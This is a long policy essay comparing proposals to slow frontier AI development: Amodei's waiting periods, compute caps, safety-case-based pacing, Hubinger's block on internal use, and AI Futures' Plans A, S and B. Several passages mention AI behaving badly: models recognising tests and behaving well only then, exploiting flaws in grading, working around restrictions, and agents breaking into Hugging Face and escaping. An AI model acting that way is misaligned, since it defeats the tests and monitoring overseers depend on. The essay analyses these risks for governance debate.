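A federal law is almost impossible to start in January, since the Congress elected in November does not meet until then. A late start would matter because a waiting period delays only the progress made after it begins. In the example where research speeds up 2.7-fold before a SAR arrives, a 60-day wait in force from the beginning causes a delay of about 60 days. If the law took effect when research was already 1.65 times as fast as at the beginning, the delay would be about 30 days. Lifland and his colleagues expect a SAR in 2027, so on their forecast, taking a few months to pass the bill could halve the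 delay.

The assumption that every improvement has to wait could also fail. Amodei's outline covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could use smaller improvements without waiting. Suppose research speed doubles every six months, and the law exempts any model that would speed up research by less than 10 percent compared with one that has completed its wait. The company's models improve by 10 percent in about 25 days, so it could always use a model that was 35 days old, despite the nominal 60-day wait. If the wait were only 14 days, the same exemption would leave the rule with no effect, because models would improve by only about 5 percent in that time.

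Anthropic's promise avoids this problem, at least on paper, because it applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", even if the advance is not significant. But Lifland's figures of two and four weeks depend on Anthropic continuing to wait throughout takeoff, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The promise also binds only Anthropic. If a competitor were a week behind and did not wait, it would reach a SAR first, and the world would gain about a week.

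Lifland thinks the experiment is useful partly as practice. The embedded evaluators could see whether staff followed the rule when a deadline was close, and it would be better to find faults in the rule's definitions during a 14-day trial than under a law with a 60-day wait.

### The six-week training delay

Lifland estimates a delay of two to three days "from a capabilities delay perspective", but he suspects the true delay is slightly longer. Amodei considers the same six weeks substantial because he compares them with the gaps between companies, while Lifland considers how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive.

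A rough calculation suggests that the smaller figure, Lifland's two to three days, is low if the next model is a big step forward. Suppose the postponed model eventually catches up completely because Anthropic trains it with better methods. The company then loses only the help that the model would have given its researchers during the six-week delay. To lose two to three days out of 42, research would have to run 5 to 7 percent slower without the model. If the model would have made research 25 percent faster, the loss would be about eight days, which is still a small fraction of six weeks.

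Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, though, that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and a count of days captures neither benefit. Better security could preserve months of the American lead if it stopped China from stealing the next model. Successful alignment work might make the model safer to use for research, which would matter even if the model arrived on the same day.

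The work may also achieve very little. Anthropic could spend the six weeks on security and still have weights that a capable government can steal. Two to three days is therefore a fair estimate of the delay, but it does not capture the value of the whole measure.

Some readers doubted that there was much delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have moved its chips to later training anyway. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Whether Archimedes was right makes only a few days' difference to Lifland's estimate, but it matters more for whether Anthropic gave up anything commercially.

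### Häggström's and Mowshowitz's responses

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much less polite about the 14-day wait than Lifland, although he calculated a larger effect than Lifland did. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would give people 6 × 14 = 84 more days before a likely catastrophe. This figure is deliberately optimistic, since it assumes no progress during the waits and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

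Under Anthropic's actual promise, the company continues research with the previous model during each wait. If every generation doubled the speed of research, the company would do as much in each 14-day wait as it could do in seven days with the new model, so it would lose seven days per generation. Six generations would add 42 days, half of Häggström's total. This is closer to Lifland's four weeks, and some of the remaining difference may arise because Häggström's point of no return could come later than a TED-AI.

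Häggström objects mainly to what Anthropic is comparing itself with. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. The AI Futures estimates give some support to 85. A journey at that speed takes about 6 percent longer than one at 90. If a SAR would otherwise arrive in the middle of 2027, about seven months after the essay, a two-week delay would make the wait about 7 percent longer.

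He thinks the driver should stop the car. He accepts that three extra months of life would normally be wonderful, but points out that Amodei could instead abandon the project. He also objects that Amodei wants a longer wait only if competitors must wait too. A company on course to destroy the world, he argues, should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's position. He argued that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when another company in the race does, Anthropic would increase the danger by stopping alone. The numbers are only an example, but the two sides disagree about how much it matters which company builds superintelligence first. It matters little if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and Häggström's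 rule is then hard to fault, but falling behind has a real downside if Anthropic's methods would make a large difference.

Dearnaley's argument is more persuasive against stopping than against waiting somewhat longer than 14 days. On Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set Anthropic back by about two months by the time of a SAR. That could erase most of a lead of a few months, so Anthropic has an understandable reason not to adopt it alone. A 30-day wait would set it back by roughly one month. The case for staying ahead doesn't require a wait as short as two weeks unless Anthropic's lead is very small.

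Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's lead does as much good as Amodei believes. He says the company is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, which encourages its competitors to do both. He considers even Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place. If so, Anthropic could wait longer without losing all of its influence over safety practices.

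But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that, for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. This gives a short wait some value that a delay estimate leaves out. Two weeks may be enough for Anthropic's staff to find a faulty monitoring program, or a model that works around its restrictions, before thousands of copies start helping with research. They are very unlikely to discover in that time how to align a system more capable than themselves.

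## Why AI Futures rejects slowing only when a model is judged unsafe

A waiting period applies to each significantly better model, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous. Under Amodei's fifth principle, the government would hold a model back only if its capabilities had outrun the company's safety and security. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how promising this is compared with a compute cap, but he leaves the argument to Alek Westover's post on the AI Futures Project's blog, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). The post criticises an approach that was already popular in the industry. It came out on the same day as Amodei's essay, and some of its objections fit Amodei's version better than others.

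### From the company's argument to a halt

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company that wants to deploy a model writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model, used in a specific way, will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors examine the argument. If they find it convincing, the company continues development as fast as it can. If they don't, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns, for example by retraining the model, monitoring it more closely or giving it less access. It can then submit a new argument.

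The easiest safety case to make is that the model can't cause a given harm. Testers can check this fairly directly, for example by seeing whether the model can break into a well-defended network. Once a model is capable of the harm, the company has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model wouldn't try. Both claims are much harder to establish, especially if the model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

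In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes between progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. Under safety-case-based pacing, restraint depends on evaluation, because a company slows down only after somebody has noticed a problem. A compute cap restrains a company even if the evaluators notice nothing.

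### A perfect detector of dangerous deployments

Westover imagines giving auditors a "magic box" that correctly predicts whether deploying a given model in a given way would cause direct harm, such as hacking another company. He argues that even with this box, it would be a mistake to control the pace only by blocking the deployments it flagged.

One reason is the risk of theft. Suppose a company is a month away from building a model too dangerous to deploy. The box flags nothing, because the model doesn't exist yet, but a thief who took the company's methods and data could build it and use it without any auditor. Westover cites press reports of outsiders getting into Anthropic's systems, in one case within 12 hours by the hackers' own account, and he thinks national governments could steal methods too. He objects that a rule about deployments leaves security out of the decision, though he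 doesn't claim that weak security alone justifies a pause now. Companies might do better to pause later, once their models can help secure their systems.

This objection is good against the narrow rule but weaker against Amodei's. Amodei would block training as well as deployment, and he requires progress on both security and safety, so a regulator could stop a company from training a model it couldn't protect. But his principle would not cover methods a company discovers while its models are still below the threshold, and these may be exactly the methods a competitor needs.

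Westover also thinks that waiting until a model is judged unsafe makes it harder to coordinate. Competitors and foreign governments have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. Slowing down now is better evidence that a company is serious, because others can see what it gives up. A halt that depends on a future judgment also has no set date, so it could surprise governments and leave them too little time to reach an agreement. Published thresholds would give them some warning, though not much if models were improving quickly.

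His last worry about the box is that companies would avoid releasing models, or running them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. The public would then know less about what the best models can do. This worry applies more to real auditors than to a perfect detector, which wouldn't need such tests. Compulsory testing by a government agency, which Amodei also proposes, would partly solve the problem because the company would no longer choose all the tests.

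The thought experiment shows that better evaluation alone can't fix a rule that considers only direct harm from deployments, but it doesn't show that every conditional rule fails. A box that correctly estimated the danger from everything a company did, including the danger of theft, would avoid most of these objections. Westover's ideal is quite close to that. He would like a competent team to continuously decide how much AI research should go on and what type, but he doesn't think people could agree on such an arrangement or write it into law.

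### Braking near the edge

Westover compares pacing based on safety cases to driving towards a cliff with a plan to stop near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

The faster AI progresses, the wider the safety margin a company needs. Suppose auditors take 60 days to reach a verdict, and the company keeps improving its models in the meantime. If capability doubles every year, the models are 12 percent more capable by then. If it doubles every 90 days, they are 59 percent more capable. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, so the analogy supports a wide margin but doesn't necessarily count against thresholds. But the regulator would have to guess how wide to make the margin, and AI Futures itself badly underestimated how fast Anthropic was speeding up.

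An earlier blog post by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, draws a different lesson from the same uncertainty, arguing that nobody can time a complete pause well because nobody can say exactly when the critical period will come. If people pause too early, they use the extra time when safety work has less effect, and they stop learning about when the critical period is likely to come. The post favours measures that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax with a variable rate. This supports Westover's case against relying on one late stop, but it also counts against the strictest measure he suggests, allowing no computing power for AI research.

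OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something between the two. Companies would adopt a series of common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure that Amodei credited to OpenAI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve. However, he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

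Like perplexity, loss is only an indirect guide to danger, because it doesn't reflect later training. A series of limits deals with part of the cliff problem, because companies would have to stop and check well before the edge. But the scheme is precise only about when a company has reached a limit. Somebody still has to judge whether the company's understanding and monitoring are good enough to go past it.

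### Judging a model that is capable of harm

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about confusing arguments, while the companies would be under great pressure to continue. He expects this to lead to safetywashing or regulatory capture, in which companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

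The premise has good support from outside AI Futures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She values outside auditors but thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

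Pressure could affect the outcome even if every auditor were honest. Suppose auditors wrongly approve a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, and the company may revise its argument and try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since auditors would remember their earlier concerns. Still, each resubmission would give them another chance to approve the model wrongly.

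The timing of the decision matters too. A commenter on *evhub's shortform*, the LessWrong page where the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger posts short pieces, made this point about models that reason in a form people can't read. Companies could promise not to train such models, or they could train them and then show that people can monitor them well enough. The commenter preferred the promise, because "it is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". By then the company has paid for the model, and its staff will be arguing about what the tests mean.

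Outside auditors would be less exposed to this pressure, but they would need enough access to challenge the company's judgment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Companies do sometimes slow down despite the pressure. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. OpenAI also paused training after the attack on Hugging Face. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports that Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". The pause is encouraging, but it came after the kind of incident that a safety case is supposed to prevent.

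Anthropic's pause on releases, which it began because of weak misuse classifiers, is a better precedent. But staff can test a classifier fairly easily by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it misses. They have no comparable test for whether a model would turn against its developers. Westover's objection is therefore strongest for loss of control, which is also the risk AI Futures fears most.

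### Vague standards and long halts

Westover considers two further problems less serious. Safety cases will probably be complicated, so it would be hard to write a standard for them into law. Without a clear standard, regulators or auditors might be stricter with one company than another for reasons unrelated to safety. A compute cap leaves less room for uneven treatment because the same percentage can apply to every company, although someone would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research.

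Legislators can make a standard for blocking models more precise than Westover suggests, at least in one respect. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential bill drafted by Anthropic would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures define how much harm counts, but a regulator also has to know how likely the harm must be. A 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar disaster might or might not qualify as a threat, and nobody knows how to estimate whether the chance is really 1 percent.

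The other lesser problem is that safety-case-based pacing might stop development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Westover's prediction that the system wouldn't stop dangerous models at all could also come true, because the outcome depends on how auditors treat an unconvincing argument. If nobody can make a good safety case for a dangerous model, lenient auditors will approve weak cases, while strict ones will block every such model until the science improves.

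AI Futures wants a long international halt, so it would be strange for the group to object to long halts in general. The worry makes more sense for a halt that binds only American companies. Even then, the United States may have more room to slow down than its lead of a few months suggests. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. If American companies used only a tenth of theirs for research, that would still equal about 90 percent of China's entire supply. This advantage wouldn't help if strict auditors stopped American research altogether, and it is less useful if China pools its chips while American companies compete. Parrack's figure therefore suggests that a slowdown would put the American lead at less risk than an open-ended halt would.

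### Westover's stopgaps

Westover thinks there is already enough evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face, that developing AI at full speed isn't safe. He would therefore restrict research now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. He suggests several restrictions, which a government could use separately or together:

- Companies could not use models made in the last six months for AI research.
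- They could not use any model made after January 2026 for AI research.
- They could spend nothing on computing for AI research, or at most 10 percent of their spending on computing at the end of 2026.

The six-month lag is two to three times as long as the wait Amodei recommends for a law, but shorter than the nine months AI Futures suggested in August. The January 2026 limit would become stricter over time. When Westover published his post, the newest permitted models were ten months old, and by the end of 2027 they would be nearly two years old. Auditors would only have to check when a company made a model, which is much easier than measuring how capable it is. The law would have to treat an old model as new after any further training. Otherwise, companies could keep improving a model from January 2026.

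A limit on spending would have the most immediate effect. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of its research computing power would go through the period of rapid self-improvement about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The estimate assumes that the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in equal proportion. Six is plausible because it falls between two results from Greenblatt's formula. Methods would improve 2.8 times more slowly if the cut left the amount of labour unchanged, and ten times more slowly if AI did all the work and its labour fell in proportion to the number of chips.

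The 10 percent limit also differs from the 15 percent cap that Dean and Larsen proposed because it is a fixed amount, while their cap grows with a company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power at the end of 2026, and its supply doubles every six months. A year later it has 400 units. It could use 60 of them for capabilities research under the 15 percent cap, but only about 10 under Westover's limit, or somewhat more if chips became cheaper. His limit is therefore far stricter, even though the percentages are similar, and companies would presumably fight it much harder.

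### Hubinger's case for blocking internal use

In November Hubinger argued that blocking companies from using new models internally is a better way to slow AI than reallocating their computing power. He mostly had in mind a system in which a risk assessment decides whether to block a model.

Hubinger had defended conditional rules before, in comments on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to pause under certain conditions. He insisted that the conditions were very clear, although he thought they were not yet enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. He argued that such a policy could also cover new concerns. For example, if models became good at correcting their own mistakes, a company could set a threshold for that ability and deploy models above it only where it could directly evaluate the software built around them.

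In an earlier post as evhub, Hubinger also proposed requiring a minimum share of computing power that would shift resources towards alignment research, and called the idea "very concrete, verifiable, and enforceable". He reasoned that companies know what their chips are doing, as do many employees, who could report a violation. A commenter suggested allocating 60 percent to customers, 15 percent to internal safety research open to the public, 10 percent to outside safety researchers and 15 percent to anything else, and guessed that this would roughly halve the pace of progress. The 15 percent for anything else is the same as Dean and Larsen's cap.

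There is a good case for blocking internal use when the risk is high. Like a waiting period, it protects against sabotage by the newest model. It also rewards careful companies, which is why Amodei prefers limits that depend on safety. A cap, by contrast, slows harmless and dangerous work alike, so researchers who want to make a model better at reading X-rays would have to compete for chips with researchers trying to automate AI research.

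Lifland replied on Hubinger's page, then published a post with Dean comparing caps and waiting periods. As Lifland and Dean acknowledge, their post considers these restrictions on their own, while Hubinger was mostly discussing them as part of a system based on risk assessment. The exchange therefore involved two separate choices, which the table sets out. One is whether a proposal is conditional, and the other is which inputs to research it restricts. Lifland had already distinguished the two in his post on disclosures.

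| | Restrict computing power | Restrict the use of models |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap | Amodei's waiting period; Westover's six-month lag |
| Only if the risk seems too high | The Institute for Progress's thresholds for moving chips to other work | Hubinger's block on internal use; Amodei's fifth principle |

The comparison is between the two columns, where Lifland and Dean only weakly prefer caps, while Westover's argument is about the rows. AI Futures could accept much of what Hubinger says about internal use and still reject his reliance on risk assessments. Two of Westover's own stopgaps do restrict the use of models.

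The choice between a conditional rule and a cap depends largely on which mistake is worse. Under a conditional rule, the company continues at full speed if auditors miss a danger, while under a cap, useful work takes longer than necessary if they fail to recognise a safe model. Lifland and his colleagues expect a SAR in 2027, which leaves auditors little time to improve their methods, so they have reason to prefer the risk of delay. The argument for a cap is weaker if dangerous models are many years away and good tests are likely to arrive first.

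A law could combine the two approaches by capping every company and letting those with convincing safety cases exceed the cap. This would reward careful companies, and a company without a convincing case would stay under the cap. But companies would put the same pressure on auditors to grant exemptions, so this would work only if exemptions were small or rare at first. Wang's fixed testing period is more modest and avoids this difficulty because it gives staff time to look for problems without requiring anyone to certify that a model is safe.

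### Is AI Futures consistent?

Lifland rejects risk-based blocking as the main way to slow AI, but he wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. In August the AI Futures Project had gone further and said a limit on risk was probably the ideal system. These positions are compatible. Under any of the group's long-term plans, Westover would have governments set the pace partly on the basis of risk assessments. He objects to making them the only way to slow AI before anyone knows how to do them well. His complaint about looking only at deployments doesn't apply to the August limit, which would have covered all the risk from a company, including the risk of theft.

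Lifland accepts that the power to block has many problems, including some that Westover describes. Officials could favour one company over another, and they would have no better science than private auditors.

His position is harder to reconcile with Westover's warning about a stamp of approval. If the government can block a model and chooses not to, many people will conclude that the model is safe, and political support for a cap may weaken. Congress could reduce this danger by stating that a decision not to block a model is not a finding that it is safe. Keeping companies open to lawsuits, as Amodei insists, would also help.

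AI Futures may soon have to decide how much this matters. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress offers the power to block without any cap, Lifland's reasoning suggests accepting it, because that would be better than leaving the decision to companies. On Westover's reasoning, the power could leave the public less safe if it led lawmakers to think they had dealt with the problem.

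## Why AI Futures wants a pause and an agreement with China

Lifland's biggest disagreement with Amodei is about how much American laws can achieve while China keeps developing AI. Compute caps, waiting periods and a power to block models would bind only the companies that American law can reach. Lifland thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slower progress, and the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He concludes that the slowdown will probably have to be international, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

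### Would safety take many years?

Lifland doesn't think anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. AI companies hope that AI will speed up safety research, but he calls their plans for this "nebulous" and doesn't expect them to solve the problem that soon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, gives more detailed reasons for a similar view. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training sets billions or trillions of values automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Companies have also failed to solve problems that look much easier, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules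 and stopping models from exploiting flaws in how engineers grade them. The hardest problems will probably appear only once models are too capable for people to recover from a mistake. These are good reasons to expect alignment to be difficult, but they don't establish how long it will take, and MIRI's researchers say only that a halt might have to last decades.

Amodei is more hopeful. In September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Scher and colleagues, he has also put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. The two views are compatible, because he thinks the risk depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make.

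Much of the disagreement is about how much AI can speed up safety research. Six months would be enough for five years of work at today's speed if AI made research ten times as fast, but only one year of work if AI doubled the speed. So Amodei could accept that alignment needs many years of work at today's speed and still think a short slowdown is enough. However, people have the most reason to distrust the models that could help most.

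AI Futures also wants an agreement because superintelligence could concentrate power in very few hands, even if alignment turned out to be easy. *AI 2040*, the group's scenario setting out Plan A, warns that a handful of people, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligent AIs for some months. Slowing the race inside the United States would not prevent this.

### How far ahead is the United States?

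The American lead is about six months to a year, according to recent estimates. In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

A comparison of individual models suggests the lower end of that range. In a comment on Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, StanislavKrym noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on 23 October. An American model had first beaten that score on 23 April, six months earlier. *AI 2027* also put China about six months behind in mid-2026. In the scenario, China later steals an American model and the gap shrinks to two months.

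This comparison covers only publicly available models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead could be longer. But even a one-year lead would be far short of "many years", which makes this the better supported of Lifland's two premises.

His conclusion also depends on what China does while the United States slows down. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries are progressing at the same speed, and American companies then halve their speed. China catches up after twelve months, when the Americans have made only six months of progress and so have delayed their AI by six months. If they had stopped completely, China would have caught up after six months, and the delay would also have been six months. As long as China continues at full speed, the United States can gain only as much time as its lead, whether it slows down or stops.

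But AI Futures argued in August that China would slow down too, because it would have less to copy. If China fell to three quarters of its earlier speed in the same example, it would take 24 months to catch up with American companies working at half speed, and the delay would be a year. If it fell to half speed, it would never catch up. This weakens the group's case that a short American lead makes an agreement necessary, though China would have to slow down a great deal for the delay to grow from six months to many years.

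Abu Baker thinks the first phase of a slowdown needs an agreement only between Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google, not one with China. He reasons that the United States could slow down for about a month without losing its lead. Lifland would also start without China, but he expects the United States to run out of time to slow down alone.

### Pausing first

Lifland wants the pause both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. As Westover argued, a visible sacrifice now is more convincing than a promise to slow down later.

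A pause would also give China a reason to drag out the talks. If it needed six months to catch up, its position would improve with every month of negotiation. Lifland thinks the United States should resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. This will be hard to judge, because a government stalling for better terms looks much like one that has already decided to race. A fixed date for reviewing the pause would help, but he doesn't propose one.

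The US and Chinese governments were at least discussing AI. Fears of an AI catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Lifland would accept either Plan A or Plan S as the result of the talks. Plan B is for the case where they fail.

| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan B |
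|---|---|---|---|
| China's role | Partner in a slowdown | Joint leader of a halt | Competitor |
| AI development | Continues slowly | Stops above a low limit on training | Continues as slowly as the US can afford |
| Duration | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Until people can build it safely, possibly decades | As long as the US can stay ahead |

### Plan A: a slow, public route to superintelligence

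In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 2040*, the blog post announcing the scenario, that the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under AI Futures' plan, companies would have to make all their AI research public. Governments could then see what everyone is doing and enforce the limits, and dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. Several companies in several countries would then advance together. The countries would also deliberately enter what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The name echoes nuclear deterrence, so presumably each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the other broke away from the deal.

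Open research reduces the advantage of cheating, since a secret project would start from the same knowledge as everyone else. But it would also let the secret project use everything the honest companies published. Plan A's limits apply mainly to large computing clusters, so the plan could fail if somebody published a method that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubted that the delay could last nearly that long. The commenter expected superintelligence within a few years once millions of AIs as good as top human experts were at work. The objection is serious because governments would have to hold back AI while existing AIs were working out how to improve it. It is weaker if the limits on computing power keep those AIs scarce or confine most of them to work other than improving AI.

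Other critics say that America would never agree, or that China wouldn't. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists both among the common objections, along with complaints that the plan is much too slow and that it is still too fast. AI Futures isn't confident about the politics either. It recommends Plan A but gives it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). The group considers Plan D, a path without an international deal, the most likely, at 25 to 50 percent.

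### Plan S: an international halt

Plan S is a halt like the one MIRI's researchers set out in a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run it through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later.

The treaty's main rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

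To enforce this, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would combine company reports, sales records, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers and their own intelligence. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

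By a rough calculation, the limit of 16 chips seems sensible. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level of training. They would reach the level that needs approval in about a week, so small groups could break that rule fairly easily, but only slightly.

Better methods are a harder problem, since they get more capability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can't observe ideas directly, as they can chips, so they would depend on interviews and whistleblowers for this part of the treaty. As methods improve, the fixed training limit will permit stronger models. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took nine times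 as much computation.

The treaty has to include more countries than the United States and China. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They expect most countries to join voluntarily, for security and access to AI. The coalition would impose sanctions on the rest and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects.

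AI Futures acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the new powers could help authoritarian governments. It also acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist, and proposes building up to the full treaty in stages.

Readers of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued over which agreement to pursue. One wanted to use the growing political momentum for Plan S, and found it abhorrent that Plan A would have people hand over to AI in little more than a decade. Another replied that no ban can last forever, and that when it ended the world would face the same choice again, when China might be a much stronger competitor. This is a weakness of a halt without an end date, although decades of safety research could make the later choice much less dangerous.

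### Plan B: slowing down while competing

If there is no deal, Lifland would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

The time Plan B gains depends mostly on those strategies. If the United States could cut China's speed by half, American companies could also go at half speed and keep their lead. Dangerous AI that was 18 months away would then take three years. If China's speed didn't change, the American companies could gain only as much time as their lead.

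AI Futures has good reason to treat Plan B as a last resort. Export controls are the mildest way of slowing China, and Amodei wants them too, but harsher methods, such as sabotage, could provoke retaliation or even war. American officials would also need a good estimate of China's progress. If they overestimated it, they would let their own companies race needlessly, and if they underestimated it, they could lose the lead. Plan B would also leave one country, and perhaps one company, in control of the first superintelligence.

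### What Amodei thinks about China and about pausing

Lifland infers that Amodei believes domestic rules alone could make the risk very small. He admits that Amodei never says so, and bases the inference on how seldom the essay mentions international coordination.

The inference is only partly fair. Amodei restates his September plan, including the step in which the United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. In a footnote, he praises the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. An outline of an American law would also be mostly about America. But Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he doesn't say that this depends on China. He probably wants coordination but doesn't regard it as essential.

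The hotline that came out of a Chinese state visit in September doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could help in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use it to explain that the break-in was an accident before China treated it as an attack.

Amodei and AI Futures disagree more about what an agreement should contain. Under Plan A, American companies would publish their research and let competitors around the world catch up, whereas Amodei wants to protect the American lead.

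That lead is also behind one of Amodei's objections to a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The objection is much stronger against a unilateral pause than against one that China joins. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises the confusion between the two in a dialogue where one speaker keeps proposing that both countries stop training new models, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead. The first speaker would rather discuss whether China would refuse, or agree and then cheat in secret. Lifland can't dismiss Amodei's objection so easily, because the pause Lifland proposes would begin before China had agreed to anything.

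Amodei also objects that people would lose the benefits of AI. In his September essay he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Plan A and Plan S would both let people keep using existing models, but they would delay the benefits that require stronger ones. Suppose each year of delay led to six million deaths that AI would have prevented, about a tenth of all deaths in a year. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Somebody who accepts Amodei's estimates of the danger should therefore be willing to wait if waiting helps even slightly. His remaining objection is that companies can build AI safely. It matters more, because a delay has little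 value if they already know how to do that.

### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the United States could do it without falling behind China. He thinks it could, because its real advantage is computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable.

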